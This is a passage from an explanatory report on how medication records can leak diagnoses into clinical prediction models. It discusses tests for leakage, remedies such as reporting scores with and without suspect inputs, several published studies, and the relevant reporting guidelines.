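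Whether to exclude a medication input often depends on how strongly the drug indicates the diagnosis. Taking diabetes drugs is almost proof of diabetes, but heart failure drugs are less conclusive, so a model must still use other information to identify heart failure.

### One medication list, three targets

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling weak. A nurse records that she takes metformin, warfarin (to prevent clots) and prednisolone (a steroid that suppresses the immune system) at home. A few minutes later, a model makes three predictions for the emergency doctor. All three drugs are on record by then, so whether to exclude any of them depends on why she takes it and what the doctor would learn from each prediction.

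| Drug | Diabetes among the discharge diagnoses | New gastrointestinal bleed | Intensive care admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Exclude: she takes it for diabetes, and the doctor can see that | Keep: weak evidence about her general health | Keep: shows a chronic disease that may complicate her illness |
| Warfarin | Keep: doctors do not give it for diabetes | Keep: makes bleeding more likely and more serious | Keep: shows a risk of clots and of bleeding |
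| Prednisolone | Keep: can raise blood sugar and cause diabetes | Keep: can add to the risk, especially alongside drugs like ibuprofen | Keep: weakens her defences and can hide signs of infection |

Metformin leaks the diagnosis in a model that predicts diabetes, but it is a legitimate input for predicting intensive care admission. Warfarin is an acceptable input for all three targets, but it would be a leak in a model that predicts atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that is one of the main reasons for taking it. Prednisolone would be a poor input for a model meant to find undiagnosed inflammatory disease.

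A different user or a different kind of record can reverse the decision. If the diabetes prediction goes to the clerk looking for missing codes, metformin should stay. The warfarin on the woman's home list was fine to include, but if she starts to bleed and a doctor orders vitamin K to counteract it, that order should be excluded because it is a response to the bleed. A new infusion of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, would be just as revealing in a model that predicts intensive care admission.

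Mechanical ventilation leaked the outcome in the COVID-19 model of intensive care admission, but it is a legitimate input in some other models. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome* describes a model that estimates at hospital discharge how disabled patients with this nerve disease will be a year later. The model includes ventilation because staff know by discharge who needed it, and the paper warns against using the model to make predictions on admission.

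### What each test can show

Researchers can also test how much a finished model relies on medication records. The simplest test is a medication-only baseline, a model that receives only the drugs. Ramadan and colleagues used the same design to predict death from discharge codes alone. A high score shows that the drugs carry a lot of information about the label, but not that the information is illegitimate. The Bologna medication score, for example, predicted death without this kind of leakage. A low score does not rule out leakage either, as the dementia drug example showed.

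Ablation measures what the drugs add to the other inputs. Withholding the drugs from a trained model shows how much that model depends on them, while retraining it without them shows whether other inputs can replace them. The two results can differ a lot. A diabetes model retrained without metformin might perform almost as well because the records also list glucose test strips, which reveal the diagnosis too. A large drop in performance is also ambiguous, because a drug can provide legitimate evidence as well as reveal the diagnosis.

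The loss in performance can look small, even when the leak is serious, if researchers report only the AUROC. When Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues removed ventilation from the COVID-19 model, the AUROC fell by 0.12, but precision, the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. Bao and colleagues consistently found that leaks raised the area under the precision-recall curve by more than the AUROC. On their simulated hospital data, a simple model's area under that curve was 0.45 with the leaking inputs and 0.27 without them. When an outcome is rare, precision depends mainly on which patients the model ranks highest, and a revealing input moves the patients who have it to the top of the ranking.

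Scoring treated and untreated patients separately shows whether a model works on untreated patients, who most need it. As the hypertension calculations showed, treated patients can raise the overall AUROC well above the AUROC for untreated patients alone. This is the most useful test for a home medication list, but like the others, it needs careful interpretation. Untreated patients tend to have milder disease, which is harder to detect, so part of the gap would exist without any leak. In a diabetes model, some untreated patients also already know they have the disease and control it by diet.

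Scoring patients before treatment serves the same purpose for drugs started in hospital, as in the Epic sepsis test. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off time in advance and repeating the test with other cut-offs. The cut-off could be the first note that mentions a suspicion, which is written close to when clinicians recognise the condition, but doctors write such notes inconsistently. A test order has a clearer time but may be routine. The start of treatment is well recorded but usually comes late. Yang and colleagues also warn that each cut-off changes which patients remain and how common the outcome is among them, so the fall in performance does not directly measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement. For metformin, scoring before treatment is rarely possible because the treatment began years before the visit.

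Importance rankings list the inputs that a model relies on most. They showed that the Maine model relied on blood-pressure drugs. Albu and colleagues suggest building a trial model on the training data and checking its ranking early. In their example, a history of bloodstream infection is the strongest predictor of a bloodstream infection during the current stay, which may mean that the current infection was included in the history by mistake.

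Ranking inputs by importance exposes a leak only if someone already has reason to distrust the input. Warfarin at the top of a list for gastrointestinal bleeding would be a good sign, because the drug raises the risk of bleeding. A leak can also stay hidden if the model relies a little on each of 20 blood-pressure drugs, so that each ranks low. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither a ranking nor a single ablation can establish how much clinical judgement contributed to a prediction.

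### Can any statistical method detect leakage?

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no calculation can identify a leak, and for an ordinary table of inputs and labels they are right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients with a disease take a certain drug, as do 45 of 9,000 patients without it. If the disease is diabetes and the drug is metformin, the drug is a leak. If the disease is liver damage and the drug causes it, the drug is a legitimate and important risk factor. Every AUROC, ablation and ranking would be identical in the two cases because the counts are the same, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the drugs do.

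The claim is too strong when more than the table is available. Timestamps let a program find records from after the index time. Measurements that don't depend on a doctor's suspicion also help. For example, UK Biobank blood tests showed that about half of the "new" diabetes cases already had blood sugar in the diabetes range.

Testing a model on live data can expose a leak that earlier tests missed. Tang and colleagues built a model at Duke University's hospitals to predict whether children would develop sepsis within six hours. Its AUROC was 0.936 on the original test data and 0.937 on later records. In a two-month silent trial, they then ran it on current patients without showing the results to bedside staff. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30, and the model raised one for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. In the training data,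 they had cut off the records of children with sepsis when the sepsis began, and a step in the model's calculations allowed it to distinguish these short records from longer ones. Without that step, the AUROC was 0.782.

The live data differed from the training data, so a simple statistical check, counting the alarms, revealed that something was wrong. But metformin is on the home medication list in both datasets, so a diabetes model that relied on it could produce the expected number of alarms and an excellent score in a silent trial.

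Software packages have the same limit. Korkmaz offers an index that compares a leaky version of an analysis with a guarded one to measure how much the leak inflates a score, but the researcher must decide which inputs to distrust before building the guarded version. Statistics can show that a model behaves oddly and measure the effect of a suspect input, but whether that input is legitimate depends on its source and the model's purpose.

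### Comparing the remedies

Excluding every drug from the model's inputs is the only remedy that needs no medical knowledge, and it removes all the drug names that could reveal the diagnosis. But for the woman on three drugs, it would remove eight legitimate inputs to get rid of one leak. Other data would still contain traces of treatment, such as the effect of warfarin on a blood test.

Dropping only the drugs that doctors give for the target condition would have kept all eight, but listing those drugs is difficult. The list has to include drugs for early and late disease, other uses of familiar drugs, and any new drugs, and it has to cover every table and note in which a drug can appear. Mistakes are easy to make. The German hospital study, for example, deleted the word "furosemide" from notes but kept the prescriptions.

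Excluding a drug for only one diagnosis is harder when a benchmark has many targets. MDS-ED, which leaves out all medications, predicts 1,428 diagnoses from one set of inputs, so removing metformin only when predicting diabetes would require a separate model. Such a benchmark could instead keep medications as inputs and leave patients on diabetes drugs out of the diabetes score. None of the remaining patients would be taking metformin, so it could not help the model rank them. The model may have learned less from glucose than it would have without metformin as an input, but the score would at least show this weakness.

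Every prediction task needs a time limit on its inputs to remove treatments that staff start after the index time. This limit does not remove drugs on the home medication list. Stricter limits, such as the gap periods used in cancer prediction, also remove real evidence. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes the same problem in clinical notes. It recommends reporting results with the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission excluded, but calls this a blunt instrument because a meaningful mismatch between the notes and the patient's physical state is most likely in the last day or two before a death.

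The remaining option is to publish results with and without the suspect inputs. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used data on 442,067 people from an American health survey and ten models trained to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. Before training any of the models, they sorted the inputs into tiers by risk of leakage.

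| Inputs | Number of inputs | AUROC, range over ten models | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.89 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Without earlier heart disease diagnosis and chest CT scan | 37 | 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Also without earlier stroke | 36 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| Only facts that people can report without a clinician's involvement | 15 | 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.22 |

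Removing two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05 and reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by more than a third. The choice of model made little difference, since all ten were within 0.005 of one another before and after the removal. The familiar figure of 0.89 depends on knowing about people's earlier heart disease.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole loss to leakage. Both inputs carry some legitimate evidence, because angina often comes before a heart attack and people have chest scans for many reasons. Even with the cleaner inputs, the model still predicts something that people know about themselves. The method would suit drugs well, although the suspect inputs here were not drugs.

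It also suits cases in which treatment helps define the label. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating an analysis with label definitions that leave out antibiotics, to show that a good score does not simply reflect the hospital's routines.

For a model with a single target, it is usually best to exclude the drugs given for that target and, if the aim is to find new disease, the patients who take them. For a benchmark with many targets and unknown users, it is better to publish two scores, one with the suspect inputs and one without. This takes little more than an extra training run, provided that the benchmark's makers choose the suspect inputs in advance. Otherwise entrants can quote whichever score looks better.

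### The cost of leaving out every drug

A doctor can see dangers in a medication list that may not show up in the other data. Some common antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a patient on warfarin who starts one can be at risk of serious bleeding within days, even though her blood test was normal on arrival. Prednisolone can suppress fever and dull abdominal pain, so a patient with a perforated bowel may look only slightly ill. A model that has the steroid as an input could learn to give mild symptoms more weight, but without the medication list it would score her like any other patient with a normal temperature.

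Adding medications as inputs sometimes barely changes a model's scores, as in the Stanford emergency benchmark. But a score averaged over all patients can hide a benefit for the few who take immune-suppressing drugs. If they make up 2 per cent of patients, even a large improvement for them would barely move the average. Benchmark makers could check for this by scoring these patients separately.

A benchmark that excludes medications also differs from clinical practice, where a doctor would ask what the patient takes. If doctors aren't allowed to ask, a hospital would learn little about them or the model from comparing the two.

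In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) describe a New York model that was useful because of its medication inputs. It was meant to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. Preparing a bed took about two hours, during which the patient occupied a space in the emergency department, so an early prediction would save time. They chose medications given in the department as inputs because these were the earliest recorded sign that a patient would be admitted.

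A first model, tested on 4,784 patients, reached an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then collected a larger dataset of 154,580 patients and added the final diagnoses.

| Inputs and patients in the larger dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medications only, all patients | 0.68 |
| Medications only, patients with at least one recorded drug | 0.80 |
| Medications and final diagnoses, all patients | 0.88 |

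About half of the patients had no recorded drug, probably in part because of a fault in data collection, and this explains the low score of 0.68. Krause and colleagues investigated individual predictions by removing a patient's inputs one at a time until the prediction changed. In the medication-only model, the antibiotic vancomycin predicted admission and ibuprofen predicted going home. The model that also had the diagnoses hardly used the drugs. Of 115 patients whose prediction depended on a diagnosis of sepsis, 114 were admitted.

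The researchers concluded that the diagnoses were leaking the label, because doctors decide on admission at about the time they settle the final diagnosis. The model that used them was approximately looking up the admission rate for each diagnosis, and its predictions came too late to save much time. The researchers judged the medication-only model more useful despite its lower score.

This reverses the usual roles, with treatments as the legitimate inputs and diagnoses as the leak. It also shows why it matters who uses the prediction. A doctor who has just ordered vancomycin may already expect to admit the patient, but the person who prepares the beds does not know that yet.

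The evidence that the model is useful is limited, though. It comes from the judgement of a team that included an emergency doctor, and nobody measured whether patients got beds sooner. The inputs recorded which drugs a patient received but not when. Some patients may have received vancomycin after the decision to admit them, while they waited for a bed, and in those cases the medication-only model would also have had leakage. The study used drugs given in the department, so it cannot show how useful a home medication list would be.

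### What the reporting and bias guidelines ask

Two sets of guidelines for prediction models cover parts of this problem. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge a model's risk of bias. They check whether all the predictors would be available when the model is meant to be used, whether the people who assessed the predictors were unaware of the outcome, and whether the outcome is defined without using the predictors. They also check whether the predictors suit the intended use.

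The question about availability gives no reason to exclude metformin on a home list. The question about awareness arguably does, because the doctor who prescribed it knew about the diabetes. But a reviewer could easily miss this, because that question is easier to apply to someone reading a scan than to someone writing a prescription. The question about definitions also gives a reason to exclude metformin if the diabetes label counts it as proof of the disease.

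Asking whether an input would be available at prediction time can be effective when reviewers apply the question strictly. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias for their predictors, mainly because they used information from after the prediction time. Seven final models included the number of days the catheter stayed in, although they were meant for use around the time of insertion or admission. In one study, infected patients had their catheters for 21 days and the others for 7. Nobody can know this duration on the first day, and an infection may itself prolong the stay.

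Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist, authors should describe the model's purpose and intended users, define each predictor and state how and when it was measured, and report any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. The item on treatments is useful for problems such as the pneumonia model that learned to associate asthma with lower risk. But the checklist covers what authors report, so a paper can follow it fully and still use a drug that reveals the diagnosis as a predictor.

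*REFORMS* warns more directly that any input that acts as a proxy for the outcome can cause leakage. Its examples are the hypertension drugs in the Maine model and the antibiotics in Epic's model.

Researchers can use these guidelines together to decide what to report about a medication input, although none of them specifies how to handle a particular drug. For the diabetes prediction above, two sentences would be enough: "A nurse records home medications on arrival, before the prediction, and the emergency doctor can see them. We removed all glucose-lowering drugs because they would give that doctor no new information, and we report the results with and without them."
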